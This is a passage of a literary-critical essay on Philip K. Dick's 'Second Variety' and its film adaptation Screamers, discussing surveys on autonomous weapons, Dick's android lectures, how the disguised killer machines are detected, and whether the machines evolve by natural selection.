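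These results are strong evidence against the claim that campaigners have frightened the public with a film-maker's phrase. They are weaker evidence about the lasting influence of stories, because a question about films only reminds people of what they have already seen, and nobody was randomly assigned to be a fan. People who distrust machines may enjoy films that express that distrust. The same difficulty affects later surveys that linked science-fiction viewing to attitudes toward artificial intelligence, such as those by Brewer and colleagues (2022) and Nader and colleagues (2022).

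Arguments for building the weapons can sway opinion too. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reports in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that public support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. Leone's excuse is also an argument from necessity. Carpenter replied on the same blog, in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that Horowitz had used only scenarios favorable to the weapons. She wrote that he would have called it unfair if she had first told respondents about weapons that went haywire or turned on their masters. A summary of "Second Variety" would describe such weapons, so it would be as unfair a preface to a survey question as Leone's remark. Dick's readers at least hear the case for necessity and then see what comes of it.

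A survey of the public can't show whether fiction influences the few people who decide on weapons. Carpenter studied the campaign for a ban more directly in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, by interviewing leading advocates and observing their events. On the government side, Shippey mentions H. Bruce Franklin's observation in *War Stars* (1988) that Harry Truman, who ordered the atomic bombing of Japan, had grown up on magazine stories about wonder weapons. This does not prove that the stories affected Truman's decision, but it suggests that fiction might make leaders too hopeful about a new weapon as well as too afraid of one. Hendricks has that hope at the start of "Second Variety", when he thinks the claws may already have won the war.

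## The view that the story is about telling humans from machines

In his own comment on "Second Variety", Dick wrote that his "grand theme" was "who is human and who only appears (masquerading) as human", and that it "emerges most fully" in this story. He considered no question more important, because without an answer people could not be certain even of themselves. He did not mention weapons or a new species.

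Dick wrote the comment in 1976, more than twenty years after the story, while preparing *The Best of Philip K. Dick* (1977). T. S. Miller, who reviewed a reprint of Dick's collected stories for Strange Horizons in 2011, found that the author's notes in it came from earlier collections that Dick had supervised. Miller's advance copy omitted the note on "Second Variety" and printed one on a story that wasn't in the book. By 1976 Dick had published several novels about androids, or artificial people, including *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), and had written two lectures on the subject, so he was looking back at an early story with this later work in mind.

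### What Dick meant by an android

Dick gave the first lecture, *The Android and The Human* (1972), at a science-fiction convention in Vancouver. *Science-fiction...comes of age* (Walsh, 1972), a preview in a local newspaper, described the topic as the contrast between the authentic person and the "reflex machine". Dick said that he had often written about constructs masquerading as humans, usually with a sinister purpose, and that the theme now seemed obsolete to him. He worried more about people whom governments, ideologies or drugs had made obedient and predictable. He said that an android mind cannot make exceptions and repeats the same response whether or not it works, while a human in sudden trouble tries one response after another.

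The voices on the bunker radio, which keep telling Hendricks to come down, fit this description, but Tasso does not. By the standard of 1972, she behaves like a human being. When Hendricks says he knows no way to reach the Moon, she turns away and offers him more coffee. At the rocket she reasons with him, knocks him down, tells him he is about to die and finally promises to rescue him.

The second lecture, *Man, Android and Machine*, which Dick wrote in 1975, is closer to the story. In it he describes an android as "a thing somehow generated to deceive us in a cruel way". It smiles and offers a handshake that is "the grip of death". In the story, Klaus shakes hands with Hendricks when they meet, and again before Hendricks walks down to the bunker. But Dick also says that the difference between humans and androids lies in behavior. He says a person without empathy is the same as an android,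 and a machine that interrupts its work to help someone deserves to be called human. In his note on *Human Is*, a story he wrote a few months after "Second Variety", he likewise says that kindness is what sets people apart from "rocks and sticks and metal". In that story a wife protects the alien who has taken over her cruel husband's body, because it treats her well.

Looking for kindness would not have helped Hendricks identify Tasso as a machine. She drags him out of the battle, makes him coffee and sits beside him all night, and he thanks her. She tells him she saved him because she expects him to get them both away. Kindness may be what makes someone human, but Hendricks can see only helpful acts, and a killer can have reasons for those. Dick warned in 1975 that a gentle mask might hide a killer.

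### How the disguises work

However the factories came to make machines that look human, each disguise only has to make a soldier lower his guard, not pass a medical examination.

The Wounded Soldier exploits the duty to help a comrade. Rudi says these machines came to the Soviet lines "knocking and begging to be let in", and the men let them in because they were watching for things that looked like machines. The missing leg gives the soldiers a reason to help and explains why the visitor moves awkwardly.

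David exploits pity. "Soldiers are suckers for children," says Klaus, and the Russians took the boys in and tried to feed them.

Tasso lets the soldiers come to her. Men from the Soviet bunkers took turns visiting her cellar for sex, and Rudi says that he and Klaus were "saved by our lusts" when the Davids attacked. Dick never explains why she left her visitors alive. With Hendricks she relies more on earning his trust and making herself useful. She warns him about Klaus, covers him at the bunker and pulls him to safety. By dawn he is badly hurt and has no other ally.

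Klaus has the plainest disguise, that of a nervous conscript as frightened as everyone else. His fear gives him an excuse after he kills Rudi.

### From David to Rudi

Hendricks notices nearly everything that is wrong with David and explains it away. Besides refusing food, the boy answers in a few words and never changes expression. His skin is dry and rough, which Hendricks blames on radiation. His stare is so blank that Hendricks asks whether he is blind. When David says he was waiting in the ruins "to catch things" to eat, Hendricks imagines him living on rats and gophers. He expects a child of the war to talk as little as this machine does. The next day Klaus asks whether he ever suspected the boy, and Hendricks says he "noticed nothing unusual."

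The soldiers on the ridge know that David is a machine because they have seen the same boy many times. A David can pass for a child only when it is alone, and their photographs show one on a road, then two, then three exactly alike.

That night Klaus kills Rudi, and Hendricks does nothing to prevent it. Rudi begs Hendricks to stop Klaus, but Hendricks has drawn his own pistol because Klaus told him to. Klaus's only evidence that Rudi is a machine is a whirr he thought he heard during a card game. Rudi's remains show that he was human. Nobody had suggested drawing a little blood first, a test that the film *Screamers* adds.

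It is unclear whether Klaus made an honest mistake. Tasso suggests that he did not, but she has her own reasons for saying so. If the varieties know as little about one another as she later claims, Klaus may really have taken Rudi for a rival machine. Hendricks, who is also afraid, believes that Klaus panicked, and he spares him, saying "No more killing."

Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, reads those words as both a sign of Hendricks's humanity and the cause of his downfall. The first claim is persuasive, since Hendricks shows the empathy that Dick later made the mark of a human being. But his mercy toward Klaus does not ruin him. If he had let Tasso shoot Klaus, he would have seen that Klaus was a machine and trusted her a day sooner.

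### Why exposing Klaus does not clear Tasso

Hendricks makes his worst mistake after Tasso destroys Klaus. He decides that Klaus was the Second Variety and stops looking for another impostor. All copies of a variety look alike, so his reasoning would be sound if there were exactly three varieties. The Wounded Soldier is the First and David is the Third, so Klaus, if he was also a claw, would have to be the Second, and Tasso, who looks like none of them, would have to be human.

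Nobody has any reason to think that there are only three varieties. The two plates on the cellar wall suggest that there are at least three. Klaus encourages the error when he announces over Rudi's body that they have "all three types identified". If there is a fourth variety, one disguise is still unidentified after Klaus is exposed. If the total is unknown, any number may be unidentified, and catching one impostor doesn't show that anyone else is human.

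The Russians had already made this mistake when they discovered the Wounded Soldier and assumed, until the Davids came, that he was the only type. Hendricks repeats it when he knows of more types and assumes that there are no others. Even at the end, when he has seen four, he cannot know whether there is a fifth.

Klaus's exposure as a machine should have made Hendricks more suspicious of Tasso. Until then, the only humanlike claw he had talked to face to face was David, who could barely hold a conversation. Klaus smoked, sweated, turned pale, flushed and argued for his own innocence. Once Hendricks knew a machine could do all this, Tasso's cigarettes and coffee were no longer much evidence that she was human. Shooting Klaus did not prove she was on the human side either, since she had told Hendricks that the varieties did not seem to work together.

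### The clues to Tasso

Tasso's vague answers about her uniform and her cellar are the first hints that she is a machine, and readers can find many more on a second reading. Nearly all of them also have an innocent explanation.

| When | What Tasso does or says | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On the cot | Watches Hendricks without blinking; her eyes are large and dark, like David's | She is wary of a strange officer |
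| On the cot | Avoids saying how she reached Normandy | She doesn't want to discuss her past |
| Beside Rudi's body | Checks for wheels and calmly reports that there are none | The war has hardened her |
| On the morning walk | Knows that each variety comes from a different factory | She has watched the claws, as she says |
| After the bomb | Stands and fires steadily while Hendricks lies injured | She knew when to brace herself |
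| By the fire | Puts a cold hand on his forehead | The night is cold |
| By the fire | Says that without the bomb they would "no longer exist" | English is not her first language |
| Before dawn | Says that "no human being" can live there | She means herself too |
| In the rocket | Praises what "you people" have built | She is a Russian talking to an American |

The blast is the most suspicious clue, because it throws Hendricks on his face and cripples his arm. But Tasso also seems human when she complains that she is not used to walking and jumps back as rats run through the ruins. Hendricks is concussed for most of their time alone, and he has little reason to put the clues together because he thinks he has already found the Second Variety.

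### Where critics place the story

According to Miller, "Second Variety" is one of the early stories that readers most often single out as anticipating Dick's famous novels, along with "Impostor" (1953) and "Human Is". He thinks the revelation of the disguised machine is predictable, but that the coda is a grimmer and more substantial reflection on humanity and inhumanity. He compares the story's paranoia to that of "Who Goes There?" (1938), in which an alien can take the form of any man at an Antarctic base. Dick did not invent the hidden impostor, since Campbell, who also wrote "The Last Evolution", had already used one there. SFF Remembrance pairs the story with Dick's "Colony" (1953), where the impostors are everyday objects, and finds that both create horror by confusing the real with the fake.

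Barlow calls "Second Variety" Dick's first android story, although Dick was not yet using the word. (He misremembers the ending, saying that the varieties fight one another.) But he suggests that "Impostor" is the earliest clear ancestor of Dick's later treatment of androids. Its hero, Spence Olham, flees from authorities who say he is an alien bomb. He believes he is human until he finds the real Olham's body, and the realization sets off the bomb. Dick's remark about being unable to know oneself fits "Impostor" much better than "Second Variety", in which no claw shows any doubt about what it is.

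Patricia Warrick, whose *Mind in Motion* (1987) is among the most thorough studies of Dick's work according to SF Encyclopedia, included the story in *Robots, Androids, and Mechanical Oddities*, the 1984 collection she edited with Greenberg. The collection's synopsis on Worlds Without End raises the questions of what is human, what is a machine and whether they differ. It also quotes a rule that a human being must refuse to obey any ideology and must remain unpredictable. That is close to what Dick said in Vancouver, but none of the soldiers in "Second Variety" talks about being human in such terms. Warrick also coined the phrase "metaphorical androids", which Barlow applies to people who behave like machines.

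### Which one is human, and what is human

Dick's lectures ask what makes someone human, but the people in the cellar want to know which of them is human. They all agree that they can tell by whether a body contains flesh or wheels. In 1972 Dick imagined a man who shoots a robot and sees it weep and bleed. The robot shoots back and sees smoke rise from the man's electric heart. In "Second Variety" the evidence is clearer, since Rudi has bones and blood, Klaus has gears, and nobody disputes the result. Barlow thinks Dick started out looking for a clear line between android and human and found that he only confused things. This early story still has the clear line, which is a reason to be careful with the 1976 note.

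Imitating people also has a simple military purpose, since the Russians could shoot anything they recognized as a robot. If soldiers had let stray dogs into their bunkers, a factory might have built a robot that looked like a dog.

A defender of Dick's note can reply that the humans in the story have become unfeeling killers too. In the opening scene, Eric and Leone watch the Russian runner closely enough to see his stubble and the tape on his cheek. "Want him? Or can I have him?" asks Eric. Leone tells him to wait, but only because the claws will do the job. In 1975 Dick described the android as a detached spectator who does not care what happens to other living creatures, and the two men come close to that as they watch the runner die. Angus Taylor sees Dick's special subject as the way modern social organization estranges people from their authentic nature, and this description fits an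 army that leaves its killing to machines.

Still, the soldiers have some feeling left. The killing unsettles Eric and Leone once it is over, and Scott pushes the view sight away in disgust. Hendricks takes David along even though two people make an easier target.

The scene at the rocket supports the reply better, because anyone watching Hendricks and Tasso would have had trouble telling which was human. When Hendricks sees there is only one seat, he still believes Tasso is a young woman who has saved his life, and that whoever stays behind will probably die. Tasso suggests that she might get the Moon Base to send a ship back for him. Hendricks makes no such offer and tries to take the seat by force.

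## What the film Screamers makes of the story

Christian Duguay's film *Screamers* (1995) takes most of its plot from "Second Variety" until the hero reaches the rocket. There he offers the only seat to the woman he is falling in love with, and she refuses it. She is a machine herself, and she dies protecting him from a killer machine that looks exactly like her. The film differs most from Dick's story when it suggests that a weapon made to kill people could come to care about one.

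### From *Claw* to *Screamers*

Dan O'Bannon, who wrote the film *Alien* (1979), adapted the story before Hollywood had taken much notice of Dick. He told Den of Geek that the film rights to Dick's stories were then "ridiculously cheap", and he thought his partner Ronald Shusett had paid $2,000 for an option on the one that became *Total Recall*. Most accounts date O'Bannon's script to 1981, but *Screamers Blu-ray Movie Review* (Larson, 2019) cites the film's press kit, which dates it to 1980. An interview with Dick from October 1980 already mentions the screenplay.

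The producers called the project *Claw*, and Dick went to a party they gave in 1981, according to Time's *That Old Feeling*. In an interview published in late 1982, after his death, he said the producers sent him every script change and treated him "like a human being". The makers of *Blade Runner*, by contrast, had scolded him for using the word "android" in an article about their film. Dick said O'Bannon had written a winning script with an ending "better than my original story", and that its last line made him shriek and fall over backwards.

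The film did not come out until 1995. In *Screamers*, Erickson (2019) describes legal disputes over the project and a succession of production companies, some of them bankrupt. Miguel Tejada-Flores eventually rewrote the script. According to Larson, O'Bannon had kept the Cold War conflict between American and Soviet soldiers, but the Soviet Union had since collapsed, so Tejada-Flores moved the war to a distant planet. O'Bannon did not learn that the film existed until after its release, when his agent called about his screen credit.

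Accounts of the film often include Dick's praise, but it is uncertain whether he was praising the ending that Duguay shot. His comment, printed in a film magazine in 1988, does not describe what happens. Little White Lies' *Discover the out-of-time futurism of this ’90s…* reports that O'Bannon said the characters and basic plot survived the rewrite, which makes it more likely that Dick was praising the same ending. The film closes without dialogue on a teddy bear that begins to move. Dick could still have meant this scene, because the last line of a screenplay can describe what the camera sees, and a moving bear might well make a reader shriek. But the dialogue and the setting both changed, and O'Bannon's remark is too general to show how his draft ended or which writer made the heroine fall in love. Dick died thirteen years before the premiere, so he can't have approved the finished film.

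### A company's war

In 2078, the planet Sirius 6B has been at war for ten years. It is the source of berynium, a mineral that solved Earth's energy crisis but gives off deadly radiation when mined. When the miners refused to continue, their employer, the New Economic Block (NEB), bombed them. Miners and scientists formed the Alliance, whose scientists then invented the Autonomous Mobile Swords. Soldiers call them screamers after the noise they make as they attack.

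The film keeps the story's outline but changes most of the details. Commander Joe Hendricksson, who leads the remaining Alliance troops, receives an offer of talks from the NEB and sets out across the wasteland with Private Jefferson, the survivor of a crashed transport. They pick up a boy called David. NEB soldiers shoot David, revealing that he is a machine, and the survivors begin to suspect one another.

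| | "Second Variety" | *Screamers* |
|---|---|---|
| The war | The UN against the Soviet Union, on Earth | Rebel miners and scientists against a company, on Sirius 6B |
| What the machines detect | Warmth | A heartbeat |
| What the tab does | Disables nearby claws with radiation | Hides the wearer's heartbeat |
| First type | Wounded Soldier | A small reptile-like machine |
| Second type | Tasso | Becker, an NEB soldier |
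| Third type | David | David |
| Later types | Klaus | Jessica |
| Test for a machine | None, until someone dies | A cut on the hand |
| Who leaves in the rocket | Tasso | Hendricksson, with a teddy bear |

According to TV Tropes' *Screamers*, a detailed scene-by-scene account by fans, the labor dispute has little bearing on what follows. It does affect who is to blame, though. In Dick's story, the two sides are superpowers, and the Soviet Union struck first. In the film, the weapon's builders are workers resisting an employer that was willing to poison them, and the weapon still turns on them. When one Alliance soldier says he is glad the screamers are on their side, another replies that theirs is the good side, then adds, "right?"

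The film also makes the authorities worse. In the story, the Moon Base is distant but answers Hendricks honestly, and the Russian offer of talks is real. In the film, a hologram of Secretary Green, Hendricksson's superior on Earth, tells him to ignore the NEB offer because peace talks are under way at home. Jefferson reveals that the Alliance executed Green two years earlier, so Hendricksson's own side has deceived him with an imitation human being, as the screamers do. The NEB offer is also false, and both leaderships have abandoned the planet and are now fighting over berynium elsewhere.

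### What the screamers learn

The new tab changes the way the weapon gets out of control. Dick's factories had to defeat the tab directly, with a lead lining. The film's tab only hides a heartbeat, so it is useless against a machine that can recognize people in some other way, such as a David, which can see them. The Alliance can therefore lose its protection as a side effect of better senses, even if no factory tries to defeat the tab. Erickson describes the film's tab as a transmitter that marks its wearer as a non-enemy, but the tab carries no information about sides and, like Dick's version, leaves the machine's task unchanged.

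Duguay also shows the machines gathering information, which readers of the story have to infer. In the NEB command center, Hendricksson finds a Type 1, one of the reptile-like screamers, downloading data from the mainframe. Screamers also drag the dead down to their factories. "They're scavengers and they learn," Hendricksson says, and he guesses that they might use the methane from rotting flesh as fuel. The claws in the story also take the dead, but Dick doesn't explain why. TV Tropes suggests that the screamers study the corpses in order to build human models, which is plausible, but both explanations are guesses.

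### Counting the types

The film renumbers the machines, which removes the mistake that ruins Hendricks in the story, where he takes Klaus for the missing Second Variety. Like the soldiers in the story, Hendricksson has plates from a Type 1 and a Type 3 and wants to know what other type there is. In the film, the missing Type 2 really is Becker, who combines Klaus's part in the plot with the Wounded Soldier's trick. After the fight at the Alliance bunker, Becker lies on the ground calling for help and kills Jefferson when Jefferson comes to him.

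Becker is the last type of screamer Hendricksson knows about, but Jessica is a later model, which TV Tropes calls Type V. Some of the film's machines also replace particular people. Near the rocket, Hendricksson meets what appears to be his deputy, Chuck Elbarak, but is a screamer made to look like the dead man. It repeats something Chuck said at the start of the film, so Hendricksson may have left a machine in charge of his base when he set out to make peace. Copies of particular people are harder to detect than Dick's mass-produced varieties, which a soldier can recognize by seeing two of the same kind together.

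Becker, like Klaus, murders a human companion and says he thought the man was a machine. He kills Ross, a frightened NEB soldier who keeps telling people to get off his back. Becker cites this repetition as evidence, since the Davids also repeat themselves, always asking, "Can I come with you?" Dick had said in Vancouver that an android mind repeats the same response whether or not it works. Ross fails that test although he is human, while Becker, the screamer that kills him, recites Shakespeare. One of Becker's quotations comes from *Henry VI*, where the future Richard III kills the king and declares that he has "neither pity, love, nor fear".

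Hendricksson is more careful than Hendricks, at least by the end. Once Becker is gone, he cuts Jessica's hand and is relieved to see blood. He offers to cut his own as well, but she says she doesn't need proof. The test might have exposed Klaus, whose chest was full of gears, but Jessica's model is partly biological. Her double later taunts Hendricksson: "We can smile, we can cry, we can bleed." A test based on earlier machines gives false confidence about newer ones, and the people using it can't tell when it is out of date.

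In the story, an opened body in Tasso's cellar shows whether its owner was human or a machine. In the film, Jessica is a machine that bleeds, so her actions are the only evidence that she isn't human.

### Jessica against Jessica

Jessica Hansen is a black marketeer whom Hendricksson finds with the last NEB soldiers. She is the film's counterpart to Tasso, and for most of the film she could have the same purpose. Both women attach themselves to the commanding officer and go with him to a hidden ship that only he can open.

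Duguay then reverses Dick's scene. In the story, Hendricks lunges for the single seat, and Tasso knocks him down and takes it. In the film, Hendricksson tells Jessica to go, and she refuses. A second Jessica arrives, which shows him that the first is a screamer, and he resigns himself to death. The first Jessica steps between them and fights her double until she is mortally wounded. The ship's engines burn up the attacker. The first Jessica tells Hendricksson that she loves him, and dies.

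Tasso saves Hendricks because she needs him to find the ship, which gives reason to doubt a machine's kindness. Jessica has no comparable motive. Hendricksson had already offered her the seat, so she could have taken it if she wanted to reach Earth and kill people. According to TV Tropes, she refuses because she fears her original programming would take hold again once she arrived. On that reading, she knows she is still a weapon, but something matters to her more than her task.

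This is much closer to what Dick wrote in the 1970s than to "Second Variety". He said in 1975 that a machine which interrupts its work to help someone deserves to be called human, and Jessica decisively interrupts hers. Her love for Hendricksson also recalls the kind alien in "Human Is". The film's answer to the question in Dick's "grand theme" is that a machine masquerading as human can become human. Nothing in the 1953 story suggests that Tasso could.

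The film's weakness is its execution. Larson complains that Jessica enters the film too late for a love interest and that its scenes develop unevenly. The viewer has to accept that a killing machine has changed its nature over a short and violent acquaintance. Erickson is kinder and thinks Duguay and his two stars succeed with the romantic moments near the end. But neither the blood test nor the dying declaration explains how a machine came to feel anything, or why only one of the two Jessicas did.

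### What gets aboard the ship

Hendricksson takes off for Earth with a souvenir, the teddy bear that the first David carried. He tears off his tab in disgust and throws it away, and it lands next to the bear, which starts to move.

Readers of the story may suspect the bear sooner, since Dick's bears attack people on their own. The film also gives a clue when an NEB sniper's sight marks Hendricksson, Jefferson and David as armed, although the boy seems to carry only a toy. TV Tropes infers that the tab was hiding Hendricksson from the bear. If so, he survives the most advanced screamers, but a fairly crude one gets him because he thought the war was over and took the tab off.

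The story and the film end with different lessons about runaway weapons. In the story, Tasso reaches the Moon by doing what her designers wanted, but to the wrong people. One exhausted man might have stopped her with better judgment, but the underlying fault is that the weapon cannot be recalled and has no rule against killing its owners.

*Screamers* at first offers hope, as Dick's story does not, that a weapon might become intelligent enough to reject its purpose. An army could hardly rely on this, because the second Jessica is the same model as the first and comes to kill. Even if every Jessica rejected her purpose, the simpler screamers would go on hunting, and one is already on the ship. Hendricksson has spent the film trying to detect machines posing as humans, and he forgets that the machines were dangerous long before they looked like people.

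The stakes are also less clear than in the story. TV Tropes reasonably doubts that a single robot could wipe out humanity without the means to make more of itself. Tasso is also alone, but she is going to the last human headquarters, which holds the government and industry of the losing side. The bear is heading to a whole planet of people, where it may have no factory. The final shot works better as a sign that Hendricksson is doomed than as a sign that humanity is.

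### Does the film drop evolution?

The blog post *THE READING RHEUM* (2025) argues that the film drops Dick's idea that the claws' constant improvement is a form of evolution, one that signals humankind's coming replacement. (The post mistakenly sets the story on the Moon, but this does not affect the argument.) It acknowledges that the film keeps, in altered form, the idea of machines divided against one another. In the story, one variety carries a bomb for use against the others, whereas in Duguay's film two copies of the same model fight over a man.

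The claim about evolution is half right, since the film does keep the machines' self-improvement. SF Encyclopedia's *Screamers* describes them as "self-modifying mines" that have upgraded themselves until they can pass for people, and Jessica is further removed from the first spinning blades than any machine in Dick's story. The double's list of its accomplishments sounds like a description of a new model.

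The film mostly drops the argument over whether this improvement makes the machines a new species, as Hendricks thinks, or only better killers, as Rudi does. The argument returns briefly when the reptile-like screamer attacks. "It's like an animal," says David, and Hendricksson answers, "It's an upgrade." The hero now holds Rudi's opinion, and the remark that favors Hendricks's view comes from David, who is a machine. Jessica complicates this because she shows the sort of "real potentialities" that Hendricks predicted, but she shows them by dying for a human being, which is not how one would expect a new species to begin.

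The film is no clearer than the story about how the machines change. The reference entry *Screamers 1996* complains that they are "somehow mutating and breeding on their own" and that Duguay gives no indication of how. In his review for the Chicago Sun-Times, Roger Ebert wrote that he expected such clever machines to be harder to blow up. The design of the Davids may explain this, since a machine that soldiers carry into their own bunker needs less armor than one that has to get past their guns.

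### Vest and the reviewers

Jason P. Vest discusses *Screamers* in *Future Imperfect: Philip K. Dick at the Movies* (2007). According to cinemabooks.info, the book aims to gauge how well the films capture Dick's vision of the human future. PopMatters reports that Vest criticizes acting, direction and camerawork, but that his final judgment of each film depends on how well it agrees with that vision. He ranks *Blade Runner* as the most successful adaptation and calls *Total Recall* "a curiously successful adaptation".

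*Screamers* meets this standard. Vest writes that "its serious themes and political story line make the movie worthwhile viewing". PopMatters finds this far too generous. It calls the film a dud and warns that readers who follow Vest's advice will fill their rental queues with bad science fiction. Vest and PopMatters are judging different things, since a film can adopt a writer's ideas and still be dull.

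Most of the political story line that Vest praises is new to the film. Dick's story has no greedy company, no executed official giving orders by hologram, and no soldiers whose leaders have quietly abandoned them. If these elements are Dickian, it is because they resemble his novels, and the same is true of Jessica's change of heart. The film is closer to Dick's work as a whole than to the story it adapts, which may be why Vest thinks better of it than most reviewers do.

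Reviewers who discuss the film's theme usually focus on the difficulty of telling people from machines. Ebert found the film "somewhat intriguing" for its ambiguity about who is human, which reminded him of *Blade Runner*. He also liked Hendricksson's remark to the fighting machines: "You're coming up in the world. You know how to kill each other now." The joke is that killing one's own kind is a human accomplishment. Rosenbaum (1996) recognized in *Screamers* Dick's paranoia about who is a friend and who is a killer machine, and he thought the leads were interesting, but the film didn't move him.

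Erickson thinks the film raises this question but fails to examine it. If robots could pass for people, he points out, everybody would be a suspect, and soldiers would first check whether a stranger was human. Instead, the film keeps surprising viewers with characters' true identities. This is a good criticism, particularly since the blood test comes so late. It also applies in part to Dick's soldiers, who have known about the humanlike claws for a week and still have no test.

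Erickson thinks the weapon itself is the better idea. He sees the screamers as an extension of the land mine that seeks out its victims and that even friendly troops can't defuse, and he asks how many old war zones still have leftover mines that kill children. Antony I. Ginnane, one of the film's producers, and the company Red One later planned a television version along similar lines. Collinson quotes Red One's Adam Fratto, who said that Dick was grappling with "what happens when military technology gets out of control".

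### Reception and sequel

*Screamers* premiered in Toronto in September 1995 and opened in the United States the following January, in nearly 1,600 theaters by Larson's account. The Bedlam Files' *Screamers 1995* describes an aggressive advertising campaign that invoked *Blade Runner* and *Total Recall*. The film cost $14 million and took in about $5.7 million in North America. *HOWYOULOW* (1996), in UCLA's student paper, the Daily Bruin, was among the harshest reviews, calling the film "sloppy, clueless and conceptually poor". On Rotten Tomatoes, 29% of 34 critics recommend it. The film also has defenders, and Gizmodo considers it easily the most underrated of the Dick adaptations.

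*Screamers: The Hunting* (2009), which Sheldon Wilson directed from a script by Tejada-Flores, went straight to DVD. It reveals that Hendricksson let his ship burn up on reentry, apparently to keep the bear from reaching Earth. Years later, his daughter, Lieutenant Bronte, joins a rescue mission to Sirius 6B. The team finds a dormant factory where the screamers used parts of their victims as raw material, and the team's commander accidentally restarts it while copying a screamer's design plans. The newest machines are hybrids of human and screamer that can turn a living person into another hybrid. On the way home, Bronte finds that she is pregnant and that her one surviving companion is a hybrid. In the last shot, the fetus raises a hand and extends a claw.

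## Whether the claws evolve by natural selection or by design

In less than a year the claws change from clumsy spheres into machines that can pass for a conscript or a lost child. Dick describes five stages in this change but doesn't always say who designed the new machines. The reader learns about the later stages from soldiers in a cellar, one of whom is a claw.

| Stage | What the claws are like | Who designs them | Whose account it is |
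|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow, awkward spheres that the Russians shoot as they leave their tunnels | Not stated, presumably people | Hendricks |
| 2 | Faster, bigger and more cunning; some fly, jump or have feelers | Technicians on the Moon | Hendricks |
| 3 | Able to repair themselves; people keep away from the factories | Not stated | Hendricks |
| 4 | Better types that no human planned | The claws, in the factories | Rudi |
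| 5 | Lead-lined imitations of people | The claws, in the factories | Rudi and Klaus, supported by the wreckage |

Nobody knows when the technicians lost control of the designs. Hendricks thinks of "the new designs coming up" without asking whose they are, and the squat robot that passes him on the ash could have been designed either on the Moon or by a factory. The Russians learned of the new designs about a week before the story opens, but Wounded Soldiers had been getting into their bunkers for a long time before anyone understood what they were.

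It is also unclear what does the designing. Rudi says that the claws make up new types, then that this happens down in the factories. On the last page Hendricks credits Tasso's bomb first to an underground factory and then to the Second Variety, whereas Tasso had said "we". The simplest assumption is that the machinery in a factory draws up the plans, since the new types come from there, but the claws may contribute.

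One change in the second stage doesn't seem to come from a designer. Hendricks recalls that some of the small claws "were learning to hide themselves" in the ash. If he means this literally, individual machines were learning in the field, and he doesn't say whether the next batch could hide from the start.

### How a factory might know what works

In the story, claws don't build other claws and factories don't build other factories. No one explains how information about which claws succeed reaches the factories. Any process that improves a weapon in response to the fighting needs information of this kind. If the factories changed the claws blindly and received no feedback, the claws would be as likely to get worse as better.

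The bodies that the claws carry away, under the direction of a larger robot with eyestalks, are one possible source of information for the factories. Eric has heard that the big claw that killed a platoon in its bunker also came back with remains. A factory could use the remains to count kills, or to study human anatomy before imitating it, but Dick never says what they are for.

Radio is another possibility. The Davids in Hendricks's bunker use a transmitter to answer him in the names of two of his men. Tasso expects the claws to bring in reinforcements from another area, which would be hard without messages. But any such messages would pass between machines in the field, and no one in the story mentions a report reaching a factory.

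### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what natural selection requires in a form general enough to apply to machines. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Differences in reproduction: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
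3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the third is slightly stronger than necessary. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. So for the population to change, the trait only needs to affect reproduction and be inherited.

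Lewontin later restated the conditions in much this way, and the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes his claim that they are "necessary as well as sufficient". If he is right, a population that does not meet all of them is not evolving by natural selection, even if it improves quickly.

The conditions don't require genes, or even life. Lewontin says offspring could resemble their parents because of culture as well as biology. He also says nothing has to be in short supply. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still become a growing share of the total. So the claws could evolve by natural selection even though they are made of metal, and even if the factories never run short of metal, as long as something in the story varies, reproduces and passes on its traits.

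### Claws, designs and factories

Individual claws vary a great deal, and the Russians shoot the slow ones more often than the fast ones, but claws leave no offspring. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, in which a disease kills one type of individual faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he concludes that such culling is only part of natural selection. Russian rifles could likewise leave mostly fast claws on the battlefield, but a factory following its old plans would still produce just as many slow ones as before.

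The designs are a better candidate for natural selection. All the Davids look alike, down to the ragged bear, so the plan for a David evidently passes unchanged from one machine to the next. One could say that a plan reproduces whenever a factory builds another machine from it.

This can be called reproduction even though the factory does all the work, and Lewontin describes an experiment that shows why. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed an enzyme that copies RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with the building blocks of RNA and a single RNA molecule to start from. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the altered molecules multiplied faster than the original. When the researchers added a substance that interferes with copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the mutant would gain on the original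 by a factor of about 40,000 in an hour.

The RNA in this experiment, like a blueprint, couldn't copy itself unaided, yet it evolved by natural selection. The experiment also shows that the speed of the claws' progress doesn't rule out natural selection, since a year allows many rounds of copying if each one is quick. How often a useful new variant appears matters more.

Philosophers of biology call the thing that gets copied a replicator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as the thing that meets the environment as a whole, and whose success or failure determines which replicators leave more copies. On this view a David is the interactor and its plan is the replicator, so the Russians can blow up any number of Davids without damaging the plan.

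Natural selection can act on the plans, though, only if a plan whose machines do well leads to more machines, or to more plans derived from it. Dick gives little evidence that this happens. Klaus calls the Davids the most effective type, and he and Rudi have seen hundreds of them. Perhaps a factory makes so many because they work. But if each variety comes from a different factory, as Tasso says, there may be hundreds of Davids only because their factory is large.

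Klaus makes the story's only remark about a factory dropping a failed model. Looking at the two type plates on the cellar wall, he says of the missing Second Variety, "Maybe it was abandoned. Maybe it didn't work." That would be selection among designs, but Klaus is guessing, or pretending to, and he is wrong, because the Second Variety is Tasso, who is in the room with him.

The underground factories make claws but not copies of themselves, so natural selection cannot act on them. Taylor and Dorin use the term "maker-replicator" for a machine that makes both useful goods and copies of itself. The factories in "Autofac" do both, so natural selection could in principle act on them.

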